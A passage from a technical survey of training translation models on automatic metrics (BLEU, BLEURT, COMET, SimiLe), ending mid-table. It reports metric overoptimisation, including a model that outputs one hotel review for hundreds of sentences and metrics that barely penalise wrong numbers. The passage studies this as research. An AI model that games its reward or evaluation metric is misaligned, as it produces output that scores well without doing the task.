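| English–French, ensemble | 40.35 | 41.16 | 4.46 | 4.44 |
| English–German, ensemble | 26.20 | 26.30 | | |

The human scores come from a side-by-side comparison of 500 examples. Raters fluent in both languages saw four translations of each source sentence and scored each translation from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect). The four translations came from the two ensembles, a phrase-based system, which averaged 3.87, and the human reference, which averaged 4.82.

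Wu, Schuster and colleagues suggest that 500 examples may be too few, that raters may not notice a gain of 0.81 BLEU, or that BLEU may not match quality as raters perceive it. The first ensemble scored 3.35 BLEU and 0.59 rating points higher than the phrase-based system. At that rate, a gain of 0.81 BLEU would raise ratings by roughly 0.14 points. If the difference between the two ensembles' ratings had a standard deviation of one point, 500 examples would give a standard error of about 0.045, small enough to detect a 0.14-point gain. However, the paper does not report the spread of the ratings, and a BLEU point may not correspond to the same change in ratings in both comparisons.

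Their experiments with the decoder suggest a further explanation. Beam search is biased towards short output, so Google's decoder corrects for length and penalises translations that leave part of the source untranslated. Without these corrections, an English–French model scored 30.3 BLEU on the development set before reinforcement learning and 32.0 after it. With them, the scores were 31.4 and 32.2, so the gain fell by about half. Wu, Schuster and colleagues think that reinforcement learning had trained the models to translate the full source sentence. If so, part of the BLEU gain was a real improvement, but the decoder's corrections could produce it without reinforcement learning, so the raters would have seen little of it.

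Google left reinforcement learning out of the models it trained on its own, much larger datasets. The experiment had cast doubt on whether the method improved the translations as well as their BLEU score.

### A better result with minimum risk training

Shen and colleagues had reported a clear preference for translations from a model trained on smoothed sentence BLEU with MRT. Their two evaluators did not know which system had produced which translation. The two studies differ in almost every respect that could affect the outcome:

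| | Wu, Schuster and colleagues | Shen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Rated language pair | English–French | Chinese–English |
| Starting system | ensemble of eight deep networks | one smaller network |
| BLEU gain | 0.81 | 5.2 to 7.2, depending on the test set |
| Sentences rated | 500 | 100 |
| Task | score four translations from 0 to 6 | compare two translations |
| Result | 4.46 before, 4.44 after | better for 54% and 53%, worse for 22% and 25% |

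A hundred sentences is a small sample, but the preference was strong. If the evaluators had chosen at random, a split as uneven as either of theirs would have occurred at most about 0.2% of the time.

The size of the BLEU gain probably explains most of the difference. Shen and colleagues' starting model made errors that a reader notices at once. In one example, it used "chinese" twice in a list of delegates and left out the two Senate assistants, and MRT corrected both errors. The gains were much smaller for English–French (1.4 BLEU) and English–German (1.6), and the evaluators did not rate those translations. The Chinese–English data also had four references per sentence, while the European pairs had one, so the BLEU gains are not quite comparable.

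Shen and colleagues also tried rewards other than sentence BLEU. With BLEU as the reward, all three metrics they checked on the Chinese–English development set improved. With TER as the reward, the edit rate fell from 60.85 to 53.83, but BLEU slipped from 30.48 to 30.14, and NIST, a variant of BLEU that gives more weight to rare n-grams, dropped from 8.26 to 6.02. This looks like overoptimisation of TER, and the BLEU-trained model even had a slightly better edit rate (53.48). Shorter output could be the reason, since statistical systems tuned on TER also produced shorter translations than those tuned on BLEU, but the paper does not give lengths for this model.

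### Small gains on stronger models

Transformers soon replaced recurrent networks, and reinforcement learning added little to them. Wu, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, trained Transformers on sentence BLEU for three language pairs:

| Training | English–German | English–Chinese | Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 27.02 | 34.12 | 24.29 |
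| BLEU reward | 27.23 | 34.47 | 24.72 |
| BLEU reward and ordinary objective | 27.48 | 34.63 | 25.04 |

Sampling translations at random scored 0.2 to 0.3 BLEU higher than taking them from beam search. Subtracting a learned baseline made no difference, possibly because the model's probability was so concentrated that one sample represented the rest well.

Adding training text improved the Chinese–English score more than reinforcement learning did. Sentences that existed only in Chinese or only in English, paired with machine translations, raised the score from 24.29 to 26.13 without any reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 26.73. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a survey of the field, also concluded that the method had trouble improving on strong recent systems.

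### Training with a constant reward

Gains this small could have come from something other than the reward. Choshen, Fox and colleagues tested this in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2019) by giving every output a reward of 1, regardless of quality. Their German–English Transformer scored 30.31 BLEU before reinforcement learning, 30.73 after training on a BLEU reward, and 30.72 after training on the constant reward.

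A constant reward can make a model's likely words more likely, even though its update averages to zero over all possible samples, because training draws only a few samples in each context. Suppose the model gives one word a probability of 0.9 and another a probability of 0.1. Nine times out of ten it samples the first word, and the update makes that word slightly more likely. One time in ten it samples the second word, and the update pushes the first word down nine times as hard. After only one or two samples, the likely word has usually gained probability.

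Choshen and colleagues call this the peakiness effect, in which words that are already probable become more so, even if others would bring a higher reward. In their translation experiment with the BLEU reward, the average entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next words, fell from 3.45 to 2.82. They suspect that this sharpening produced at least part of the BLEU gain. They also found that the model stopped learning when they subtracted a baseline from the reward to make its average zero. This would be surprising if the reward were driving the learning, because a baseline normally speeds it up.

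They then checked where the model ranked the next word of the reference among all possible next words. Before reinforcement learning, it ranked the reference word first in about two thirds of contexts and fourth or lower in about half of the rest. Training moved some reference words from second place to first but barely changed the other ranks in the top ten.

Simulations of a single word choice gave a similar result. The correct word received a reward of 2, the model's other top candidates received 1, and all other words received 0. REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient method, could raise the correct word from second place to first, but not from third or fourth within 100,000 steps. When the word started lower, its probability hardly rose even after a million steps. The model learns from its own samples, which seldom include an unlikely word, so that word's higher reward seldom affects training.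 MRT had much the same difficulty in these simulations, although it sharpened the distribution only slightly.

Choshen and colleagues also prove that MRT, in its usual form, does not maximise the expected reward, because it rescales the probabilities within each sample. Their counterexample is a model with one parameter θ and three possible outputs. The outputs have probabilities θ, 2θ² and 1 − θ − 2θ², and earn rewards of 1, 0 and 0.5. The expected reward is

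$$R(\theta)=0.5+0.5\,\theta-\theta^2$$

which is highest at θ = 0.25. MRT with two samples at a time settles at about 0.295 instead. The expected reward there is 0.5605 rather than 0.5625, so MRT loses very little in this case. The proof takes away a theoretical guarantee, but it does not show that MRT works badly in practice.

### When the model has something to learn

Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, thought that a model could learn little from rewards on data it had already trained on. They compared two German–English Transformers that both received BLEU rewards on IWSLT data. One had already trained on that data, while the other had trained on WMT data, so IWSLT was a new domain for it. They ran each experiment three times and varied how the model explored and how they scaled the reward.

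Exploration depends on the temperature, a setting that makes sampling more varied above 1 and less varied below 1. Scaling matters because BLEU is never negative, so an update on the raw score reinforces even a bad translation. Subtracting a running average, or rescaling the rewards to run from −0.5 to 0.5, avoids this. The last column shows how much the average probability of the model's top choice rose in the new domain:

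| Training | BLEU, same domain | BLEU, new domain | Rise in top-choice probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 34.12 | 20.35 | |
| Constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 | 115% |
| BLEU reward | 34.24 | 22.62 | 89% |
| BLEU reward, temperature 1.2 | 34.15 | 21.58 | 79% |
| BLEU reward, temperature 0.8 | 34.26 | 23.82 | 95% |
| BLEU reward, rescaled | 34.30 | 23.50 | 88% |
| BLEU reward minus running average | 34.40 | 24.53 | 95% |
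| MRT with five samples | 34.68 | 27.08 | 104% |
| Ordinary training on the references | | 29.38 | 25% |

In the new domain, the reward mattered. The constant reward made the model more peaked than any other method in the table and brought no gain. It lowered the scores during training, so the 20.35 is presumably the starting model's score. With a learning rate ten times lower, the constant reward gained 0.09 BLEU. Rescaling the BLEU reward gained almost one point over the raw reward without making the model more peaked.

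The evidence on exploration is less consistent. On the familiar data, a higher temperature moved more reference words out of the lowest ranks, which Choshen and colleagues had thought nearly impossible, but in the new domain a lower temperature gave better BLEU scores. Kiegeland and Kreutzer attributed this to the model's unfamiliarity with the new data. MRT did best in both settings, even though it lacks that guarantee.

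The disagreement is therefore mostly about where the results apply. On familiar data, even the best method in the table gained less than 0.6 BLEU, so the doubts of Choshen and colleagues about the usual practice of the time remain reasonable. But the two papers conflict on the constant reward, which gained 0.41 BLEU on familiar data in one and 0.01 in the other. Differences in training set-up may explain this, but neither paper isolates the cause. Google's result falls somewhere in between. Its English–French gain was larger than most gains on familiar data, and a constant reward would probably not teach a model to translate more of the source sentence.

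### How hard these systems optimised BLEU

None of the three studies of Transformers used human raters. Each used BLEU as both the reward and the test metric, so even the 6.7-point gain in the new domain shows only that training on BLEU can raise BLEU scores. Some of that gain probably reflects better translation, because a model that scores 20 BLEU on unfamiliar text has many ordinary errors to correct.

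Reinforcement learning has difficulty moving a model far from its starting point, which limits the harm as well as the benefit. A model can exploit a flaw in BLEU only if it sometimes samples a translation that benefits from the flaw. "The talks will not resume on Monday" earns a high GLEU score, but a well-trained model would rarely produce it from a source sentence meaning that they probably will. It would also sample the correct wording more often, which scores even higher. Google's mixed objective further limited how far the model moved by continuing to train it on the references.

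Even Kiegeland and Kreutzer's largest gain left the model 2.3 BLEU points below one trained on the same references. A system that had learned to inflate its score might be expected to exceed that level. Google's human evaluation therefore shows that a gain of 0.81 BLEU can bring no visible improvement, but it is weak evidence of what would happen if a stronger method pushed BLEU much higher. MRT is not always so limited. When Yan and colleagues later used it with the learned metric BLEURT, the translations collapsed while the score rose.

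## Training on BLEURT: one hotel review for hundreds of sentences

BLEU penalises a synonym as heavily as an antonym, so a reward that tracks meaning more closely should train a translation model better. BLEURT was an obvious candidate because it was trained on human ratings. Shu, Yoo and Ha (2021), in *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics*, trained Transformers with BLEURT as the reward for translation into English, and the results were encouraging. Two years later, Yan and colleagues trained a similar model on a newer version of BLEURT for translation from English into German. The model's BLEURT score rose even though it produced the same hotel review for more than a fifth of the test sentences.

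### Higher scores and roughly equal ratings

Shu and colleagues at the Korean internet company Naver wanted to know whether training on BLEURT would improve translations or only produce meaningless text with high scores. They took ordinary Transformers for four language pairs and trained them further on either BLEURT or smoothed BLEU.

MRT would have needed a lot of memory, because it computes the translation model's probability for every candidate, and BLEURT is a large network too. They therefore used a loss that involves only two candidates. Beam search produces ten translations of a source sentence, BLEURT scores them, and training compares the one with the highest score, y⁺, with the one with the lowest, y⁻:

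$$L=\max\big(0,\;\alpha\,[R(y^{+})-R(y^{-})]-s(y^{+})+s(y^{-})\big)$$

Here s is the translation model's own score for a candidate, and α sets the size of the margin. The loss falls to zero once the model scores y⁺ above y⁻ by a margin proportional to their difference in BLEURT. An older loss compared y⁺ with the most probable of the other candidates, which made training unstable. That candidate sometimes had a good BLEURT score, and lowering its probability could leave a worse candidate as the most probable.

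They measured the reward on validation text every 20 steps and kept the version of the model with the highest value. On the test sets, the models scored as follows:

| | German–English | Romanian–English | Russian–English | Japanese–English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU, before | 30.21 | 34.11 | 34.20 | 28.81 |
| BLEU, trained on smoothed BLEU | 30.98 | 34.47 | 35.11 | 28.92 |
| BLEU, trained on BLEURT | 28.94 | 34.17 | 33.07 | 20.75 |
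| BLEURT, before | 0.167 | 0.069 | 0.086 | 0.154 |
| BLEURT, trained on smoothed BLEU | 0.164 | 0.071 | 0.094 | 0.174 |
| BLEURT, trained on BLEURT | 0.195 | 0.077 | 0.155 | 0.202 |

Training on BLEURT raised the BLEURT score by more than 10% for every language pair, and by 80% for Russian. These percentages overstate the change, because this version of BLEURT has no fixed range and the starting scores were close to zero. The scores of individual translations had a standard deviation of 0.48, so the Russian gain was about a seventh of a standard deviation and the Romanian gain about a sixtieth.

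For three of the pairs, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk compared the models' translations. They judged adequacy (whether the meaning was right), coverage (whether any meaning was missing) and fluency. Each comparison of two models used 50 sentences per language pair, with three workers per sentence, and the majority decided. The workers did not need to know the source language, because they could compare the translations with the reference. The table gives the share of sentences for which the BLEURT-trained model won and lost against the original model. The rest were ties:

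| | Adequacy | Coverage | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| German–English | 21% won, 19% lost | 23% won, 12% lost | 17% won, 20% lost |
| Russian–English | 26% won, 19% lost | 25% won, 18% lost | 22% won, 22% lost |
| Japanese–English | 26% won, 29% lost | 22% won, 20% lost | 24% won, 22% lost |
| Combined | 24% won, 22% lost | 23% won, 17% lost | 21% won, 21% lost |

Shu and colleagues concluded that training on BLEURT clearly improved coverage and tended to improve adequacy, but the samples are too small to support much confidence in this. The combined coverage result comes from at most 150 sentences, with about 35 wins and 25 losses, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in four. The model trained on smoothed BLEU also beat the original on adequacy, winning 26% of comparisons and losing 16%. The ratings are better evidence that BLEURT training did no obvious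 harm than that it helped.

Training on BLEURT lowered the Japanese model's BLEU score by eight points and changed about 12 tokens per sentence, in sentences of about 26 words, yet the workers were almost evenly split. A large fall in BLEU can therefore come mostly from rewording.

Shu and colleagues also read 40 translations for which BLEURT had risen sharply while smoothed BLEU had fallen. They judged 25 better than before, 10 about the same and 5 worse. Most improvements were in word choice, such as "latest scientific breakthroughs" instead of "modern scientific breakthroughs" where the reference had "recent". But they noticed that BLEURT could be erratic with rare words. In an example they constructed, two translations of similar quality differed only in a surname and received very different scores.

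### A similarity reward and repeated words

Wieting and colleagues had already tried SimiLe, a simpler reward based on meaning. Its encoder, g, turns a sentence into the average of its subword vectors. The encoder learned to give sentences with the same meaning similar vectors from 16.8 million pairs of English paraphrases, without human ratings of translations. The similarity of a translation h to a reference r is the cosine of the angle between their vectors.

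Such an average does not change if the whole sentence occurs twice. In early experiments the translation models did learn to produce long outputs, often with repeated words. Wieting and colleagues then penalised outputs longer than the reference, but this favoured short ones, so they finally penalised any difference in length:

$$\text{SimiLe}=\Big(e^{\,1-\frac{\max(|r|,|h|)}{\min(|r|,|h|)}}\Big)^{0.25}\cos\big(g(r),g(h)\big)$$

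The exponent of 0.25 makes this penalty mild. An output twice as long as the reference keeps 78% of its similarity score. An output of 22 tokens keeps 97.5% if the reference has 20, so a few repeated words lower the score very little.

They trained models for four language pairs with MRT, using eight candidates per sentence, and gave the ordinary likelihood objective a weight of 20 to 40%. Translators then rated 200 sentences per pair from 0 to 5 for how well they conveyed the meaning of the reference:

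| | German–English | Czech–English | Russian–English | Turkish–English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU, ordinary training | 27.52 | 17.02 | 17.92 | 14.47 |
| BLEU, trained on BLEU | 27.92 | 17.38 | 17.97 | 15.10 |
| BLEU, trained on SimiLe | 28.56 | 17.60 | 18.44 | 15.47 |
| Human rating, ordinary training | 0.93 | 0.98 | 1.22 | 0.98 |
| Human rating, trained on BLEU | 0.85 | 0.90 | 1.21 | 1.03 |
| Human rating, trained on SimiLe | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.31 | 0.78 |

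Training on SimiLe gave the best BLEU scores for all four pairs, even better than training on BLEU, possibly in part because BLEU often gives several candidates almost the same score, while SimiLe separates them. SimiLe also had the best ratings for three pairs, although only the Russian gain over ordinary training was statistically significant.

For Turkish, the translators' ratings fell by a fifth while both BLEU and the similarity score rose. The ratings confirm overoptimisation, which BLEU did not reveal even though BLEU was not part of the reward. Wieting and colleagues found that repetition was a serious problem in the Turkish outputs but not in the other languages. They suggest that SimiLe may work only if the translation model is already reasonably good, since the Turkish model had the lowest BLEU score at the start. This is still a guess, because only one of the four language pairs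 failed.

### The universal translation

Yan and colleagues, at Nanjing University and ByteDance, used MRT to find weaknesses in metrics. They trained Transformers for English–German, English–Chinese and English–Finnish in both directions, then trained each one further on a single metric at a time. The metrics were BLEU, BLEURT, COMET and three others that build on pretrained language models. BERTScore compares the word vectors of the translation with those of the reference. BARTScore uses the probability that the language model BART would generate one text from another. UniTE, like COMET, learns from human ratings. From each run they kept the model that scored highest on its training metric, then scored it on all the other metrics.

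With BLEURT as the reward, the direction of translation made a very large difference. The changes in the table are relative to the model before MRT:

| Direction | BLEURT | BLEU | COMET | Steps to highest BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | +14.96% | −100% | −435% | 5,750 |
| English–Chinese | +28.97% | −96.77% | −349% | 3,500 |
| English–Finnish | +2.19% | −51.22% | −8.02% | 1,400 |
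| Chinese–English | +1.65% | −7.05% | +11.99% | 550 |
| Finnish–English | +0.29% | −3.67% | +0.98% | 250 |
| German–English | +0.36% | −1.27% | +2.58% | 100 |

COMET scores can be negative, so a 435% fall means the average went from positive to far below zero. The English–German model's BLEU score was 28.4 before this training and almost zero after it.

The model produced exactly the same text for 689 of the 3,003 English–German test sentences, and the same text with one letter capitalised for another 386. Together these make up 36% of the test set. The text says in German that the hotel's location was excellent and the staff obliging, then says much the same again. The German is incorrect, since it twice contains "hilfehilfsbereit", roughly "help-helpful".

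Yan and colleagues call the hotel review a universal translation because it scores well against any reference. Its BLEURT score was 0.87 against the reference "123", 0.90 against the single letter "a", and 0.83 against "May the sunshine always be with you." According to Google Research, which developed BLEURT, 0 on this version's scale indicates random output and 1 indicates a perfect translation. If the collapsed model's outputs averaged about 0.85, the rise of 14.96% implies that its earlier translations averaged about 0.74. On these figures, training that only maximises BLEURT rewards replacing an ordinary translation with the review.

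Training on BARTScore led to a cruder collapse. The German–English model translated 141 test sentences as "Mallorca!" repeated well over a dozen times, and 137 more as a shorter string of the same word. Its BLEU score fell by 99.7%. The other metrics also fell in the remaining five directions, though only slightly for Finnish–English. When Yan and colleagues used only the probability of the reference given the translation, they found universal suffixes, which a system could add to a correct translation without lowering its BARTScore.

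### Where the review came from

The English–German training data contain many hotel reviews, and Yan and colleagues list several that include the sentence "The room was clean and comfortable." They think these frequent sentences made it easy for the model to produce a review whatever the source sentence, and that the high BLEURT score then reinforced that output. Nobody has removed the reviews and repeated the training, so their role in the collapse is a conjecture.

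The reviews cannot fully explain this. The German–English model was trained on the same sentence pairs in reverse, and training on BLEURT barely changed it. The training data may determine which universal translation a model finds, but the metric must also give that translation a high score.

Yan and colleagues suspect that BLEURT does so because its training data come from the same corpora as the translation data. The evidence is thin. According to *Evaluating Natural Language Generation with BLEURT*, Google Research made the original metric's synthetic training pairs from Wikipedia sentences. For BLEURT-20, the version that collapsed, *BLEURT Checkpoints* lists about 430,000 rated pairs from WMT and 160,000 synthetic pairs derived from WMT data. Neither page mentions hotel reviews.

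The synthetic pairs are another possible cause. They were meant to show BLEURT-20 both perfect translations, which were copies of the reference, and catastrophic ones, which were made of randomly chosen tokens and so were always gibberish. If the training data contained few fluent sentences unrelated to the reference, BLEURT-20 had little opportunity to learn to score them low. This would fit the review, which is mostly fluent, but no experiment has tested this explanation.

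Later metrics have addressed this gap. Google trained *MetricX-24* on references paired with the wrong source sentences and labelled with the worst possible score. In a test made the same way, the new metric scored the mismatched reference below the proper translation in 99.29% of cases, up from 88.14% for the previous version. The training data for *xCOMET* also include random sentences as examples of hallucinations. These changes should make a universal translation harder to find, but they don't rule one out. The MetricX test uses ordinary sentences paired with the wrong source, whereas MRT can produce odd text unlike anything in the metric's training data.

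The difference between directions is harder to explain. *Learning Compact Metrics for MT* (Pu, Chung and colleagues, 2021), the paper behind BLEURT-20, reports that the rating data were heavily skewed towards English. BLEURT-20 may therefore be less reliable when the translation is in German or Chinese. However, the full-size model agreed with human raters better on translations out of English (0.523) than into English (0.225). The two figures come from different sets of systems, so they are not strictly comparable, but they gave no reason to expect the metric to fail on translations out of English.

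For BARTScore, Yan and colleagues blame the metric's design. A language model gives a high probability to text that is easy to predict, and after several repetitions of "Mallorca!" the next one is very easy to predict. This explanation is also a conjecture, though we would expect the repetitions if it were true.

### Why the stopping point matters

Training on COMET caused no collapse in any direction. BLEU still fell, while COMET rose:

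| Direction | COMET | BLEU | Steps to highest COMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | +13.38% | −14.79% | 550 |
| English–Chinese | +6.96% | −5.91% | 500 |
| English–Finnish | +2.03% | −12.20% | 800 |
| Chinese–English | +16.47% | −7.05% | 550 |
| Finnish–English | +1.53% | −2.62% | 300 |
| German–English | +7.41% | −5.10% | 450 |

For English–German, the COMET-trained model comes from step 550 and the BLEURT-trained model from step 5,750, so the BLEURT model trained on its metric for more than ten times as many steps. Any comparison of the two therefore partly reflects the length of training. In the six BLEURT runs, the more steps a model took to reach its highest score, the more BLEU it lost.

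The flaw in BLEURT caused the long training. Yan and colleagues followed the usual rule of keeping the model with the highest score on the optimised metric. With COMET, that score stopped rising after a few hundred steps, but with BLEURT it kept rising as the hotel review replaced the translations, so the rule selected a collapsed model. Checking the score on fresh validation text would not have helped, because the review scores well against any reference.

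Before the collapse, training on BLEURT had also raised COMET and UniTE scores, though BLEU and BERTScore had fallen somewhat. If Yan and colleagues had stopped training then, they might have reported a modest improvement. A developer who monitors a second metric and stops when it starts to fall would avoid this particular collapse, provided that the second metric does not have the same weakness.

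Yan and colleagues used no human raters. They identified collapses by reading the output and checking whether other metrics fell. This is enough for the hotel review, since one text cannot correctly translate hundreds of different sentences, but it does not show that the COMET-trained models were sound. Those models' lower BLEU scores may reflect harmless rewording, as the drop in BLEU largely seems to have done in the Japanese experiment of Shu and colleagues. But COMET and the other metrics could all miss the same kind of error, as Yan and colleagues acknowledge.

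### Likelihood and combined metrics

Yan and colleagues tried two remedies on the English–German model. The first was to mix MRT with the ordinary likelihood loss, as Google had done with its BLEU-like reward. When MRT had 40 or 60% of the weight, the learned metrics rose and the others stayed roughly level. The likelihood loss discourages a universal translation because a model that puts most of its probability on a hotel review leaves very little for the actual references. It does not prevent every failure, since Wieting and colleagues also mixed in likelihood and their Turkish model still produced repetitions.

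The second remedy was to combine metrics in the reward. BLEURT gives the hotel review a high score, but BERTScore had fallen by more than 100% in the collapsed model, so the review earns a lower reward when the two are combined. Training on both kept BLEU and BERTScore fairly stable and improved COMET and UniTE. Training on BLEURT and COMET raised COMET and UniTE by about 14.5%, again without much loss on the other metrics.

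To check that the repeated outputs had disappeared, Yan and colleagues calculated the entropy of the outputs on the test set:

$$H=-\sum_{y}f(y)\log_2 f(y)$$

where f(y) is the share of test sentences for which the model produced y. If all 3,003 outputs are different, H reaches its maximum of 11.55. The human references had an entropy of 11.55, and so did the outputs of both models trained on combined metrics. The model trained on BLEURT alone had 6.58, which is what a model would have if it used only about 96 different sentences equally often.

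The entropy shows that the models no longer gave the same translation for many different sources, but varied translations can still all be wrong. The gains in COMET and UniTE are also weak evidence of better translation, because COMET was part of one of the rewards and UniTE is closely related to COMET. Combining metrics protects only against errors that at least one of them detects, and the same concern arises when developers combine metrics to choose among finished translations.

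### Into English and out of English

The two studies of BLEURT conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Shu and colleagues translated only into English, and Yan and colleagues also found no collapse in that direction. For German–English, the only language pair in both studies, BLEU fell by about 4% in Shu and colleagues' study and 1% in Yan and colleagues' study.

Shu and colleagues could not have tried translating out of English, because they used BLEURT-Base, an older version that works only for English. Their success therefore does not show how BLEURT-20 would behave as a reward. But the version does not explain the contrast within the later study, which used BLEURT-20 in all six directions. BLEU fell by at least half in the three that start from English.

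Stopping early does not explain the earlier success either. Shu and colleagues also kept the model with the highest reward, so they would have kept a collapsed model if one had scored higher. Their training usually settled within one or two passes through the data. The length of training therefore probably depended on the translation direction and was not a separate cause. Models translating into English soon could not raise BLEURT any further, while those translating into German and Chinese could keep raising it for thousands of steps because each had found a text that scored higher than its own translations.

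Both studies took their candidates from beam search, ten per sentence in one and twelve in the other, so the source of the candidates is unlikely to explain the difference. The losses may matter more. The loss Shu and colleagues used stops changing the model for a given sentence once the best candidate is far enough ahead of the worst, while MRT keeps moving probability towards candidates that score above average. That cutoff could have slowed the drift towards a universal translation, but neither study tried both losses on the same task. Yan and colleagues add that beam search has its own biases, and that candidates generated another way might have led to different results.

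## Decoding with COMET: wrong numbers and names

A translation model trained to optimise BLEURT began producing hotel reviews only after thousands of training steps. MBR decoding needs no training, so it is an easier way to find errors that a metric hardly penalises. Amrhein and Sennrich used it in 2022 to look for such errors with COMET as the metric.

### The wrong year

They trained one Transformer from German to English and one from English to German, each on about 5.6 million sentence pairs. For each of roughly 1,000 news sentences per direction, they drew 100 samples. They used each of four metrics to choose among the same samples: BLEU, chrF++ (a variant of chrF that also counts words), and two versions of COMET, one trained on direct assessments and the other on MQM ratings. Neither version was trained on ratings for these sentences.

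For the sentence about the musician Green, chrF++ selected a stiff translation with the correct year, 1970. COMET selected "Three years after the creation, Green left the band in 1980", although most of the samples had the correct year. In a sentence translated into German, the translation COMET selected misspelled the Algerian president's name, Tebboune, as "Tebboene".

To see how common this was, Amrhein and Sennrich compared the numbers in each translation with those in the source, and the names of people with those in the human reference. The F1 score combines precision and recall, so it falls both when a translation contains a wrong number and when it lacks a right one:

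| | Numbers, German–English | Numbers, English–German | Names, German–English | Names, English–German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reference | 93.24 | 93.46 | | |
| Second human translation | 94.83 | 95.66 | 73.73 | 77.66 |
| Beam search | 95.91 | 95.73 | 71.55 | 70.03 |
| MBR with chrF++ | 91.22 | 93.43 | 67.59 | 62.44 |
| MBR with BLEU | 93.88 | 91.37 | 65.14 | 62.50 |
| MBR with COMET (direct assessment) | 90.34 | 89.14 | 65.33 | 54.17 |
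| MBR with COMET (MQM) | 82.35 | 77.10 | 58.15 | 53.31 |

Even the human translations score below 100, because the program counts "15:00" as a mistranslation of "3 pm". Amrhein and Sennrich therefore manually checked every number the program had flagged in the MBR output. The program had wrongly flagged about 3% of all numbers, with little difference between the metrics. Genuine errors made up 4.4% of numbers with BLEU, 4.6% with chrF++, 7.2% with the COMET version trained on direct assessments and 16.6% with the one trained on MQM.

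The evidence on names is weaker. Nobody checked the flagged names by hand, and the program probably counts "Mahmud", a normal German spelling of "Mahmoud", as an error. The direct-assessment version of COMET did about as well as BLEU for German–English but eight points worse for English–German.

Beam search had the best number scores of any decoding method. The model's most probable translation usually contains the right number, whereas random sampling introduces wrong ones that the utility metric must filter out. COMET's weakness may therefore do less harm when researchers use it to score ordinary beam search output. Amrhein and Sennrich still consider it a risk there, since good commercial systems also mistranslate numbers, and such errors may be more common in unfamiliar domains and in languages with little training data. Their own translation model was not state of the art, and a better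 one would presumably produce fewer candidates with wrong numbers.

### How a minority error can win

An invented example shows how a wrong year can win against a correct majority. Suppose the source says that a museum opened in 1962, and the model produces three samples:

- A: "Already in 1962 has the museum opened."
- B: "The museum has opened in 1962."
- C: "The museum opened in 1968."

Let the utility metric give A, B and C 0.74, 0.76 and 0.80 for their wording. It adds 0.10 when a sample is compared with itself, and subtracts 0.02 when the two years differ. Each row of the table is a candidate, and each column is a pseudo-reference:

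| Candidate | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (1962) | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.767 |
| B (1962) | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.787 |
| C (1968) | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.90 | **0.820** |

C wins with the wrong year, although the other two samples have the right one. C is penalised twice for the year, but B is also penalised once, when it is compared with C. On average, the wrong year lowers C's score by only 0.007 more than B's, while C's better wording gives it an advantage of 0.04. B would win only if the penalty were larger than 0.12.

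Drawing more samples helps less than one might expect. If a share q of the samples has the right year and the penalty is p, a candidate with the wrong year loses qp on average. A candidate with the right year loses (1 − q)p. The correct candidate's advantage is the difference between the two:

$$qp-(1-q)p=(2q-1)\,p$$

This advantage can never exceed p, however many samples agree. With a penalty of p = 0.02 and 90 correct samples out of 100, the advantage is 0.016, so a translation with the wrong year ranks first if better wording raises its score by slightly more than that.

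### A general weakness or a side effect of MBR

The errors could have had two causes. COMET might be insensitive to numbers in general. Or it might work poorly in MBR decoding, because it was trained to compare translations with human references, and MBR decoding instead uses random samples, which contain many other mistakes.

Amrhein and Sennrich separated these causes by measuring how much a single deliberate error lowered the score. They took the human reference and added, deleted or replaced one digit of a number, or replaced the whole number. They made the same kinds of change to names and random nouns. They scored each altered version against the same 100 samples as the original, so any difference in score came from that one change. They then repeated the test by altering the beam search output and scoring it against the two human translations.

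The table gives the average loss in score over both directions. The metrics use different scales, so the figures are comparable only within a column:

| Change to | COMET, samples | COMET, human references | BLEU, samples | BLEU, human references | chrF++, samples | chrF++, human references |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a number | 0.037 | 0.068 | 1.69 | 4.54 | 1.32 | 2.38 |
| a name | 0.068 | 0.123 | 1.70 | 4.87 | 2.31 | 3.87 |
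| a random noun | 0.232 | 0.360 | 1.05 | 3.59 | 1.41 | 2.83 |

With the samples as references, an error in a number lowered the COMET score about a sixth as much as an error in a noun. With human references, all the penalties were larger, but a number error still lowered the score only about a fifth as much. Most of COMET's weakness on numbers therefore remains even with human references, and poor pseudo-references make it somewhat worse.

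Replacing a single digit changed the COMET score the least, by 0.024 for German–English and 0.011 for English–German. The scores of two human translations of the same sentence differed by 0.111 on average. A harmless difference in wording can thus change the score five to ten times as much as a wrong digit, as in the invented example.

The comparison with nouns is not entirely fair, because a changed letter usually turns a noun into a misspelling, whereas a changed digit gives another valid number. Part of the noun penalty is therefore for bad spelling. BLEU appears strong with numbers because altering a noun that doesn't occur in any of the samples carries no penalty, which lowers the average penalty for nouns.

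COMET is somewhat sensitive to wrong numbers. In an earlier test at WMT 2021, it usually scored a correct human translation higher than one with swapped numbers. But the penalty is too small to decide between candidates that also differ in other ways.

Amrhein and Sennrich also used each metric to choose the sample closest to the two human references. The number score of the MQM version rose from 82.35 to 91.35 for German–English and from 77.10 to 86.01 for English–German. The direct-assessment version's scores barely changed (90.83 and 88.79). Poor pseudo-references therefore explain much of the MQM version's very high error rate but almost none of the other version's. For English–German, both versions still scored well below chrF++ (93.64).

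### Retraining on synthetic errors

COMET might have learned too little about wrong numbers because they were rare in the rated translations it was trained on. To test this, Amrhein and Sennrich retrained the direct-assessment version on its roughly 640,000 original examples and about 61,000 new ones. The new examples were German–English and English–German translations from the same data, with an error inserted in a number or name. Amrhein and Sennrich gave each one the original translation's human rating minus a fixed amount, trying 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 standard deviations.

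With the largest deduction, the average penalty for a number error rose from 0.037 to 0.393, which is higher than the penalty for nouns (0.337). The retrained metric agreed with human rankings of whole systems as well as the original did. But a replaced digit still cost less than a replaced letter in a noun, and the choices in MBR decoding improved much less than the penalties would suggest:

| F1 score | Original COMET | Retrained COMET | chrF++ |
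|---|---|---|---|
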